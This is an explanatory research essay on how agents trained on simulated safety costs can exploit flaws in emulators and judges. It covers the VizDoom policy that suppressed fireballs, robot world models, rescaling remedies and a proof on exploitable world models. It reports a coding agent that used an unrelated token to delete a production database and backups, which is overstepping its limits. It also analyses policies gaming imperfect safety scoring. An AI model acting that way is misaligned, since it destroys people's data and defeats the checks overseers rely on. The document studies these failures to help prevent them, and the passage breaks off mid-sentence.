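# Whether agents learn to exploit simulators that inform their safety judges

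## How a simulated outcome becomes a safety cost

A tool-using agent is a language model that can operate software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, whereas a chatbot returns text. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an update to the agent's policy makes the better-rated behaviour more frequent. The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action.

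Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks does little to stop it from causing damage along the way, so safety training needs a second score, for harm. Developers can produce this score without causing real harm by simulating an action's outcome and having another language model check it against written safety rules. The model's judgment becomes a cost, a number the agent is trained to minimize. An agent trained this way might learn to avoid harm, but if the simulations are wrong, it might also learn to choose harmful actions whose simulated outcomes look harmless. No published experiment has tested the whole process, from training on simulated costs to using real tools, so the evidence has to come from tests of individual steps.

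### Why developers simulate the harm

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows the danger of letting agents learn these lessons on real systems. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. When the founder asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the copy that developers use for testing. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. The founder later confirmed that the company had its data back.

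The call was so destructive because the token allowed every operation Railway offers and the backups were stored in the same volume as the data. Neither fact appears in the call itself. A reviewer who saw only the command could have mistaken it for a cleanup of test data, and a simulation written by someone who didn't know how Railway stores backups could have represented it as one.

Most cases are less dramatic, but nobody has labelled them. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, note that agent safety often lacks objective ground-truth labels. Two runs can reach similar end states even though one refused a planted instruction at once and the other followed it for several steps before stopping. Cost is another reason to simulate. *GTM* (2025), which presents a model that imitates tool responses, treats training with millions of real tool calls as economically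 infeasible.

### From an action to a number

The policy first proposes an action, such as a call that deletes a volume. The call goes to a world model instead of the real tool. A world model is a learned predictor of what an environment does next, given a history and an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, writes this as $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes the state $s_t$ at step $t$ and a candidate action $a_t$ and returns a text description of the next state. An emulator is a world model that generates the result a tool call would have produced.

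Some developers have a language model write every tool result directly. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) does this without access to the real environment, using the interaction history, the tools' specifications, a reference run and the expected response format. Others have a language model write a program once, and the program then answers the tool calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses small finite-state simulators written in Python and acknowledges giving up some real-world fidelity for cheap training. A program tracks state more reliably than free text does, but it produces only the consequences its code covers.

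The outcome then goes to a safety judge, a language model that applies written safety rules to an agent's action and returns a verdict or score. An ordinary judge reads the history, the action and the rules. A simulation-informed judge also reads the simulated outcome or environment state. The history matters because a deletion that helps one user could be disastrous for another. The outcome matters in cases like Railway's, where the action alone does not reveal the damage. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SAFEPRED*, but it screens actions at run time and does not train the agent.

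Next, the verdict has to be converted into a number. In the simplest scheme, an unsafe run has a cost of 1 and a safe run has a cost of 0, so the average cost is the rate of harm. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead scores complete runs on four dimensions: the safety of the tool use, the safety of the arguments passed to the tools, the safety of the response, and helpfulness. Agarwal and colleagues use relative scores. Their judge compares four runs of the same task in pairs, and each run earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. This method captures the difference between refusing early and stopping late. However, if all four runs are dangerous, the least dangerous can still earn the full three points, so a developer cannot use these scores to determine whether harm is below an acceptable level.

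Reinforcement learning makes the actions in well-scored runs more probable. Agarwal and colleagues exclude the text of tool responses from this update, so the policy learns from its own plans, calls and refusals rather than by imitating the tools. The simulated outcomes therefore affect the policy through both the score and what the agent reads before choosing its next step.

### Reward under a limit on cost

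An agent that never acts has no harmful actions to its name, so training must weigh cost against usefulness. The standard formulation asks for the most reward that a policy $\pi$ can earn while its expected cost stays at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a run and $C$ its cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this formulation to language models, with one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. In practice, algorithms usually work with a penalty form, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out in full:

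$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R - \lambda\,(C - d)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. Training can hold it fixed or adjust it, raising it while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets a high final value to mean that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. With a fixed weight, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so training ranks policies by $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$.

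*AgentDoG 1.5* has no explicit limit. For tasks in which an attacker has tampered with the environment, its reward is $0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$, where $U$ scores the task and $S$ is the judge's safety score. If both run from 0 to 1, a run that finishes the task but fails on safety earns 0.5, while a run that stays safe but accomplishes nothing earns 0.25. Every penalty scheme has some such exchange rate between task success and safety, even if it isn't written explicitly as $\lambda$.

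A limit constrains only the cost that the training procedure measures, so it may be less strict than it looks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), a language model predicts the cost from a free-text rule, and the method never uses the true cost in training or evaluation. An agent trained this way can keep its predicted cost within the limit while its true cost exceeds it, and nothing measured during training would reveal this.

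### The cost gap

The cost gap is a policy's expected cost with real tools minus its expected cost in simulation. A positive gap means that simulation understates the danger. Write $c$ for the true cost of a run, $\hat{c}$ for the cost the judge assigns, and mark each expectation with the environment in which the policy acts. Adding and subtracting the true cost of the simulated runs splits the gap in two:

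$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\hat{c}] = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[c]\right)}_{\text{emulator error}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\hat{c}]\right)}_{\text{judge error}}$$

Emulator error is the error that would remain with a perfect judge, because the simulated events are less harmful than the real ones. Judge error would remain even with a perfect emulator, because the judge wrongly scores the harm that the emulator describes. The two errors can cancel. A judge that flags every deletion of a storage volume, whatever the emulator writes, has a negative judge error on that action, which may make up for the emulator's omission. The errors can also add up, if a reassuring outcome leads the judge to pass an action it would have flagged without seeing that outcome.

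Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a general performance score with the opposite sign, simulation minus reality, and trace it to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Their transition and reward differences correspond roughly to emulator error and judge error. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses reward and transition errors to bound the loss from an inexact simulator, taking the maximum of each over all states and actions. A single badly simulated action can make that maximum large, so an emulator can score very well on average accuracy and still get almost no guarantee from the bound.

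A gap between simulated and real cost does not always harm training. If simulation understated the cost of every policy by exactly 0.05, the penalty form would rank the policies in the same order as it would using real costs, and a developer who knew the figure could tighten the limit by the same amount. If the gap differs between policies, however, training favours the behaviour whose cost the simulation understates most, and the gap widens as that behaviour spreads. This widening is the sign of model exploitation, in which a policy scores well under an imperfect world model because of that model's errors and does worse in reality. A single measurement after training cannot reveal it, because a large gap may have existed from the start. The real cost should also be tracked, because the gap can widen even as the agent becomes safer. For example, if the real cost fell from 0.30 to 0.20 while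 the simulated cost fell from 0.25 to 0.05, the gap would triple from 0.05 to 0.15.

### Selection is enough

Talk of an agent that "exploits" a simulator suggests some kind of cunning. The mathematics requires none. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that trains in $n$ randomly varied simulations. For any one policy the average simulated score $\hat{J}_n$ is an unbiased estimate of the true score $J$. For the policy that comes out on top, it is not:

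$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The winning policy scores highest partly on merit and partly because errors happened to favour it, so its simulated score is too high on average. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus and needs a spring setting that keeps the flight as low as possible. If chance puts too many Mars cases into the training sample, the setting with the best score is one that suits Mars, and the optimiser picks it without modelling how the sample is skewed.

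In their setting, more simulations help because the errors are random and average out. But an emulator that leaves out a kind of harm makes the same error each time, so drawing more samples from it doesn't correct the omission. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits Koos and colleagues (2010) with a similar hypothesis about robotics simulators, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem formally and finds that exploitability is inevitable once the class of policies is rich enough.

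The usual remedy, as *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, is to run the learned behaviour in the real environment, collect data on what happens, and use it to correct the world model. This is easy for a robot on a test bench or an agent in a video game, but for an agent that deletes databases, it means running the experiment that the emulator was supposed to replace.

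### Three ways to fail

A policy can learn to write harmful actions in a form that leads the emulator to simulate a harmless result. For example, the emulator may show the harm when a deletion is a plain command but miss it when the same deletion is inside a long maintenance script. Developers could test for this by rewriting the action without changing its real effect. If the simulated cost changes, the policy's good score depends partly on the wording.

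Rewriting will not uncover a blind spot, a kind of harm that the real tool would cause but the emulator seldom or never shows. Business software, where one changed record can set off a chain of automatic rules, provides some evidence of where blind spots may lie. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests whether leading language models can predict these cascading side effects, and *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) examines where the predictions fail. Given all the relevant rules and supporting data, models predicted 75–85% of the effects of the first two rules but only 4–11% of the effects of rules deep in the chain. When a rule created a new record, which produces 7 to 12 logged changes, the models either left the record out or predicted only one to three of the changes. These figures come from a manual analysis of two runs, using models with no special training for the task,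 so they are an illustration and not a general error rate. Still, an emulator that made the same errors would show a judge the early consequences of an action and omit most of the late ones.

An agent can drift into a simulator's blind spot gradually. As the agent explores states that were absent from the simulator's training data, the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment. Li and colleagues call this divergence "hallucination drift". Testing the simulator's accuracy on the agent's early behaviour therefore reveals little about its accuracy in the states the agent visits later.

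The remaining failure is that the policy acts differently once it has live tools, whose calls change real files, accounts or services. The emulator and the judge may both have been right about every action the policy took in simulation, but the policy now takes other actions. One possible cause is that live tools return different text. Liu and colleagues point to timeouts and incomplete responses, which an agent may never have met if its simulated tools always answered. An agent that repeats a payment after a timeout could cause harm that no training run contained. Another possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested rather than used. A policy with that ability could be more careful in simulation than with live tools. Replaying the simulated actions on a safe copy of the real system would miss both causes, because the policy takes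 different actions with live tools.

### An invented example with two routes

This example uses invented numbers. An agent has to free up storage space and can take one of two routes. On Route A, it checks files and deletes them one at a time, which is slow and earns a reward of 0.80. This does harm in 2% of runs, and the emulator shows all of that harm. On Route B, it deletes whole volumes, which earns 1.00. In 30% of runs, a deleted volume held something the company needed, but the emulator shows this in only a tenth of those runs. The judge is always right about what the emulator shows, harm has a safety cost of 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1.

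| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| True harm rate | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Harm rate in simulation | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Score in simulation | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Score in reality | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Training in simulation selects Route B, although Route A is better in reality. A cost limit of 0.05 does not help, because Route B's simulated cost of 0.03 satisfies it even though its true cost is six times the limit. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ would make matters slightly worse, because it would lower the penalty when the measured cost is below the limit. A somewhat higher fixed $\lambda$ would not easily fix the problem either, because Route A scores higher on the simulated costs only when $\lambda$ exceeds 20, compared with about 0.71 on the true costs.

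Suppose the agent takes Route B in 2% of runs before training. The average cost error is then 0.02 × 0.27, or 0.0054. In a thousand runs, about 26 do harm and the emulator shows about 20 of them, so a developer who checked it at this stage would find that it captures nearly four fifths of the harm. If training raises Route B to 100% of runs and the emulator stays the same, the average error grows fiftyfold to 0.27 and the emulator captures one tenth of the harm.

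## Game, control and robot policies trained inside learned simulators

The clearest case of a policy steering a simulator away from danger comes from a video game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy for VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, entirely inside a learned copy of the game. In their scenario, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved when the average over 100 consecutive games is above 750. Dying is the only harm in this scenario, so survival time also measures safety.

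### A policy that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber first had a player act at random for 10,000 games and recorded the frames and actions. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second used the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory of the game so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die in the next frame. These predictions are enough to replace the game. The policy was a linear function with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary search looked for the version that survived longest inside this learned copy of the game.

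In early experiments, the search found a policy whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs in some runs. Even when a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that players can't extinguish fireballs in the real game. The policy did not need to dodge because its movements controlled the predictor.

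The policy also had unusually good access to the simulator because it took the second network's hidden memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber liken to giving a player the game engine's internal state. A tool-using agent normally reads only the text that an emulator returns, but it writes part of the history from which the emulator predicts, so its wording can still influence the prediction.

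The remedy was to add noise. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and the simulation draws one frame from it. A setting called temperature controls how often the simulation picks an unlikely frame. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The ± figures show the spread between games.

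| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the policy reached 99% of the maximum score in simulation and then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the player did, because sampling never produced the continuation in which a fireball forms, so training did not reward dodging. Unlike the fireball trick, which the policy's movements caused, this failure of the same world model would have misled any policy.

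At a temperature of 1.15 the gap changes sign, and the policy does better in the real game than in the noisy simulation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, adds that policies that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the real game. But a developer choosing by simulated score alone would have picked 0.10, which produced the worst policy in the table. Finding the right temperature required testing policies in the real game, which is harmless in Doom.

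This case has no language model and no separate judge. A single network generated the events and predicted the deaths, so the scores cannot be split into emulator error and judge error. The published figures do not show how often the fireball trick appeared.

### Penalties for imagined accidents

Survival was both the goal and the safety measure in VizDoom. Researchers in robot control usually separate the two, rewarding progress and penalizing accidents. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large the penalty has to be when a policy learns from imagined accidents.

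Thomas and colleagues start from a list of unsafe states that an engineer supplies, such as a robot lying on the ground. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but an accident can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too fast and too close to a pedestrian for braking to prevent a collision. They assume a horizon $H^*$ such that an accident follows any irrecoverable state within $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does.

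In the imagined world, an accident is permanent and earns $-C$ at every later step. Let ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 make later rewards count for less. An action that leads to an accident can earn the maximum reward for at most $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts, so its total is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

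After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action always wins if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which requires

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The minimum $C$ rises steeply with the horizon, the number of steps an accident can take to arrive. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 that Thomas and colleagues use, $C$ has to exceed about 0.11 for a horizon of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps, and 151 for 500 steps. The simulation also has to run long enough to show the accident. Both requirements are hard to meet for business software, where models predicted few of the effects deep in a chain of automatic rules.

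The argument so far uses the true dynamics. To cover a learned world model, Thomas and colleagues let the model return a set of possible next states, and call the model calibrated if that set contains the true next state for every state and action. The agent plans against the worst state in each set. Thomas and colleagues prove that, with a calibrated model, if some action has a worst-case score of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest worst-case score is safe. This holds because worst-case scores never exceed true scores, and every unsafe action has a true score below that threshold.

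The theorem still holds when predictions are vague, but only if the set contains the truth. A blind spot means the set omits the truth, so the theorem assumes that the most important problem here does not occur. Larger sets do not solve this, because they lower the worst-case scores. In states far from the training data, there may be no action that scores above the threshold, and therefore no guarantee.

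The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested is looser than the theorem. It uses several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values, and it simulates 10 steps at a time from states the robot has visited. It also averages over the networks instead of taking the worst case, which was too cautious and hindered exploration. The researchers tried the algorithm on four simulated bodies (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid). An accident meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The policies earned as much reward as those from existing safe-learning methods, or more, with far fewer accidents. With the penalty set to zero, the algorithm learned about as efficiently but had more accidents.

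Imagined costs can therefore prevent accidents outside the world model, and any account of model exploitation has to be consistent with that. But the conditions were favourable, because training kept correcting the world model with new episodes from the target environment, which was itself a physics simulator, and because falls were detected by a fixed rule rather than by a judge that could misread them.

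Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, ask a related question: how far can a policy's real cost rise when an update relies on an imperfect model? Take a policy $\pi$ with known real cost $J_c(\pi)$ and a proposed replacement $\pi'$. The replacement stays within the cost limit $d$ if

$$J_c(\pi) + \frac{L_{m,c}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\,\delta_c\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \epsilon = \epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\right)$$

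The term with $L_{m,c}$ is the change in cost that the model predicts, and the last term on the left is an allowance for error. In that allowance, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities and $\epsilon_m$ is the largest gap between the model's predictions and reality. The factor $\delta_c$ is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's estimates of future cost.

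If the policy doesn't change, $\epsilon_\pi$ and the allowance are both zero, however bad the model is, because the real cost is already known. The allowance grows as the policy moves away from measured behaviour. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the policy changes by 0.01, the allowance is about $4\delta_c$ with a perfect model and about $44\delta_c$ with a model error of 0.05. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. With $\delta_c = 1$ and that model error, the allowance for this tiny update would therefore take up nearly half of the possible range, and few cost limits leave that much room.

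Zanger and colleagues therefore replace the worst cases with averages and estimate the model's error from the disagreement between several networks. When disagreement rises, training uses more real data and shortens the imagined runs. On three simulated robot tasks, this sharply reduced the total cost that robots incurred before reaching a good policy within the limit. An ant robot among walls it could knock over incurred a cost of 18,000, against 385,000 to 527,000 for three methods without a world model. Much of the reduction came from needing far fewer real steps. During training, the policies kept to the limit slightly less consistently than those of the other methods.

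Early trials on Safety Gym, another set of tasks, went badly, and Zanger and colleagues blame states that the robot could only partly observe. Tool-using agents also normally observe only part of the state, as in the PocketOS accident.

### Robots trained on imagined success

In 2026, world models for robots are often video generators. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy is trained inside a generator with about 5 billion parameters, which produces the next video frames from the recent frames and the robot's actions. A small image classifier then determines from the generated frames whether the task has succeeded. This is closer to a simulation-informed judge than the earlier cases, because one learned model scores outcomes generated by another, but the classifier detects task success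 rather than harm.

The typical error is a false grasp, in which the generated video shows the gripper picking up the object but the same actions fail on the real robot. If the classifier labels the video a success, training rewards those actions. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to the generator building on its own earlier frames, which lets small mistakes grow, and to the policy gradually taking actions that are rare in the generator's training data. In their tests, a standard measure of visual difference from the true video rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

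Their design addresses both sources. The generator always receives the first real frame as input, which stops the scene from drifting, and it trains on slightly corrupted recent frames so that it can handle errors in its own output. Some simulated runs begin near the point where the policy tends to fail, so that fewer generated frames come before the decisive contact. After a first round of training, the researchers run the improved policy in the target environment and retrain the generator on the recordings.

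They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that stands in for the real world in this experiment. The method raised the average success rate of a weak policy, trained on one demonstration per task, from 40.5% to 69.5%. With the same budget of 2,500 recorded runs, reinforcement learning directly in the target environment reached 44.6%, and WMPO, an earlier method that also trains inside a learned simulator, reached 50.9%.

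The most informative comparison varies whose behaviour the generator learned from. It covers two of the four task groups.

| Recordings used to train the generator | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 82.5% |

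Another thousand recordings of the old behaviour added 1.7 points, while a thousand recordings of the new behaviour added 6.7. The training curves also show the widening gap that marks model exploitation. With the original generator, imagined success kept rising while success in the target environment lagged behind, and retraining the generator narrowed the gap. Still, the policy gained more than 25 points with a generator that had not been retrained, so the generator's errors removed only part of the improvement.

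The gains also carried over to physical arms. With 30 attempts per task, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the generator as it is and estimate how far to trust each piece of its output. They feed recorded robot actions into the generator and compare the resulting video with the video of what actually happened, using measures of visual content, depth, motion and image quality. From these comparisons, another network learns to give every eight-frame clip a hallucination score $H$, where a higher score means a less reliable clip. Training then reduces the reward $R$ for unreliable clips:

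$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With a strength $\alpha$ of 0.3, a success in a clip with a hallucination score of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks reached 63.7%, which is 15.0 points above the starting policy. Most of that gain comes from training in imagination, since a version of WoVR without the refreshing step reached 60.9%, only 2.8 points below HaWMPO. On one group of tasks, the discount lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a stronger discount raised it to 66.2%. As with temperature in VizDoom, finding the right strength required testing the policies in the target environment. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 for the starting policy, but that is too few attempts to show much.

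Chen and colleagues also checked the hallucination score against 50 human-labelled clips. When a hallucinated clip was paired with a faithful one, the score ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was correct 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look better than the faithful ones. A judge that trusts simulated outcomes because they look polished could likewise favour hallucinated ones over faithful ones.

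Applying HaWMPO's formula to a cost would not discourage doubtful simulations. It would reduce the cost of a simulated accident from 1 to 0.76 when the simulation is doubtful, which makes doubtful simulations more attractive. If the simulation shows no harm, its cost is 0, and multiplication leaves it at 0. To discourage doubtful simulations, a developer would have to add a term to the cost, for example by using $c + \alpha H$.

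### What each remedy assumes

Pessimistic methods add a penalty where the learned simulator is unreliable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three of them. MOPO lowers the predicted return where predictions from several networks diverge, MOReL stops an imagined run once uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly. All three give up some useful but unfamiliar behaviour in exchange for robustness.

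Methods that rely on disagreement among networks assume that the networks disagree where they are wrong. Networks that learned from the same incomplete recordings may all omit the same danger, and then the penalty for disagreement is zero where it should be high. Language models used as emulators could likewise share a blind spot if they learned from the same public documentation.

Adding noise helps only if the world model already assigns some probability to the danger. Raising the temperature in VizDoom brought the fireballs back because the network had learned about them from the recorded games. An event that the model has never learned to represent would not appear at any useful temperature.

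Short imagined runs limit the growth of errors, but they work only if harm follows quickly. An irrecoverable state looks safe if the accident would happen after the run ends. Short runs also have to start from real states, including states close to failure if the developer wants to copy WoVR's approach. Such states are easy to collect from a robot that drops a slice of bread, but a company would be reluctant to collect recordings of databases about to be deleted.

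Updating the model on the current policy's behaviour has the best direct evidence, which comes from WoVR's comparison of recordings. But it still needs the real runs that simulation was meant to avoid, and the recordings must include the harm, which they often won't if it is rare. If an action does damage once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 new recordings contain no example.

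Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to avoid new runs altogether by asking which of two imagined transitions is more realistic. Their world model assigns a log-likelihood $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ to a segment $\sigma$, a measure of how probable the model considers those events. They model the chance that a person prefers segment $\sigma^0$ to segment $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}$$

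Training adjusts the world model until it assigns high probability to the segments that people prefer. People have to judge the segments on realism, not success. If the simulated player in a maze can pass through walls, someone judging realism would reject a run that takes this shortcut, but someone judging success might prefer it, and that label would reinforce the model's error.

RENEW concentrates the questions on states where several networks disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10-by-10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Spreading the same number of labels evenly gave 93.2% in both. The method is practical only for repairing an existing world model, because learning one from preferences alone took around a million labels to match the accuracy achieved with a thousand recorded transitions.

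A program that knew the true rules, rather than a person, supplied the labels in these tests, so the results leave out human error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the world model's accuracy but did not train policies in the repaired mazes. A model with 94.9% accuracy may still leave a wall open on the shortest route. Accuracy alone is a poor safeguard in general, given the formal result that an imperfect model can make the worse of two policies look better.

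RENEW also assumes that errors are easy to see. Nearly everyone knows that walls are solid, but far fewer people could tell which of two cloud provider responses is realistic. A reviewer might well prefer the familiar-looking one that leaves the backups intact.

### Rescaling predictions with real runs

A developer can also leave the simulator alone and correct its scores by running some actions for real, comparing the outcomes with the predictions, and fitting a map from predicted to actual values. *SCRIBE* (2026) does something similar with a judge's scores for tool-using language models. A language model rates each subgoal of a task from 0 to 3, and the researchers count how often runs with each rating go on to complete the task. If a rating of 2 precedes success as often as a rating of 3, they raise the value of a 2. The resulting lookup table changes the distances between ratings but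 preserves their order.

A monotone map preserves order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the simulator assigns a cost of 0.1 to deleting a volume and 0.3 to deleting files one at a time, while the true costs are 0.9 and 0.05. A monotone map $f$ satisfies $f(0.1) \le f(0.3)$, so no amount of fitting can give deleting the volume a higher cost than deleting the files one at a time. At best, the two costs tie. The map takes only the simulator's cost as input, so it cannot use information about the actions to correct their order.

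Such a map is still useful when the order is right but the scale is wrong, because it can put the predicted costs on the same scale as a cost limit or the reward. The result still depends on what the map is applied to. In the invented storage example, the simulated harm rates are 2% for Route A and 3% for Route B, and the true rates are 2% and 30%, so the order is right. A map that turned an average of 3% into 30% would correct the choice.

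However, training usually scores single runs, and each run in that example shows either harm or no harm. Runs that show harm keep a cost of 1. Route B's hidden accidents look the same as Route A's successes, so the map must give every harmless-looking run the same new cost $p$. Route A then costs $0.02 + 0.98p$ and Route B costs $0.03 + 0.97p$. The difference is $0.01(1-p)$, which is never more than the original 0.01 and far below the true difference of 0.28.

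Rankings can also start out good and get worse during training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy is a language model that proposes changes to how other language models are trained. Testing a proposal for real requires a complete training run, which can take about 45 hours of processor time even for a small model. A second, frozen language model therefore predicts the gain from each proposal after reading records of earlier experiments. Training rescales this prediction and cuts off extreme values, which is a monotone map. It also adjusts the result for novelty and variety.

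With a fixed set of 100 records, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end, below the 50% expected from guessing. One example of how this happened is a change to an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. The predictor rated the change between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real result was −1.46. By step 64, the policy had increased this change from 30% to 79% of its training proposals for one family of models.

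As a remedy, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added the measured results to the predictor's records. Ranking accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of the bad optimiser change fell to 8%. Unlike a rescaling map, a new record can change the predictor's ranking, because it includes both the proposal and its result. Running the top-rated proposals gave an average real gain of 17.06 on the main set of tasks, against 10.84 for proposals chosen at random from the policy's output, on a scale where the untrained policy scored −7.94.

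This experiment resembles simulated tool use more than the robot experiments do, because a language model predicts the consequences of another model's written proposals. But it measures usefulness, and a bad proposal only wastes computing time. To apply the same remedy to safety, researchers would have to carry out the actions that the simulator rates as safest and check for hidden damage, which requires a disposable copy of the real system.

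A judge's scores do not always become less accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers calibrated a judge once, on answers from four other language models, then froze it while a small model trained on its scores. Over 25,600 answers per run, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, half the error of a more conventional judge. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. However, that judge could read the complete answer it was scoring, while a judge of simulated outcomes must rely on what the simulator includes.

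## A proof that imperfect environment models can reverse which policy looks better

By the end of Lin and colleagues' experiment, the predictor ranked proposals worse than chance, possibly because that particular predictor was weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a May 2026 paper with the same lead author as the RENEW work of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, proves a more general result. If the set of possible policies is rich enough, almost any imperfect world model ranks some pair of them in the wrong order. The proof does not establish which pair is misranked, how large the error is, or whether training would ever run into it.

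### What counts as exploitable

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the agent sees a state and picks an action, the action earns a reward, and a transition model gives the probabilities of the next state. Write $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the transition model $\mathcal{T}$. Two transition models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$, here reality and the emulator, are exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

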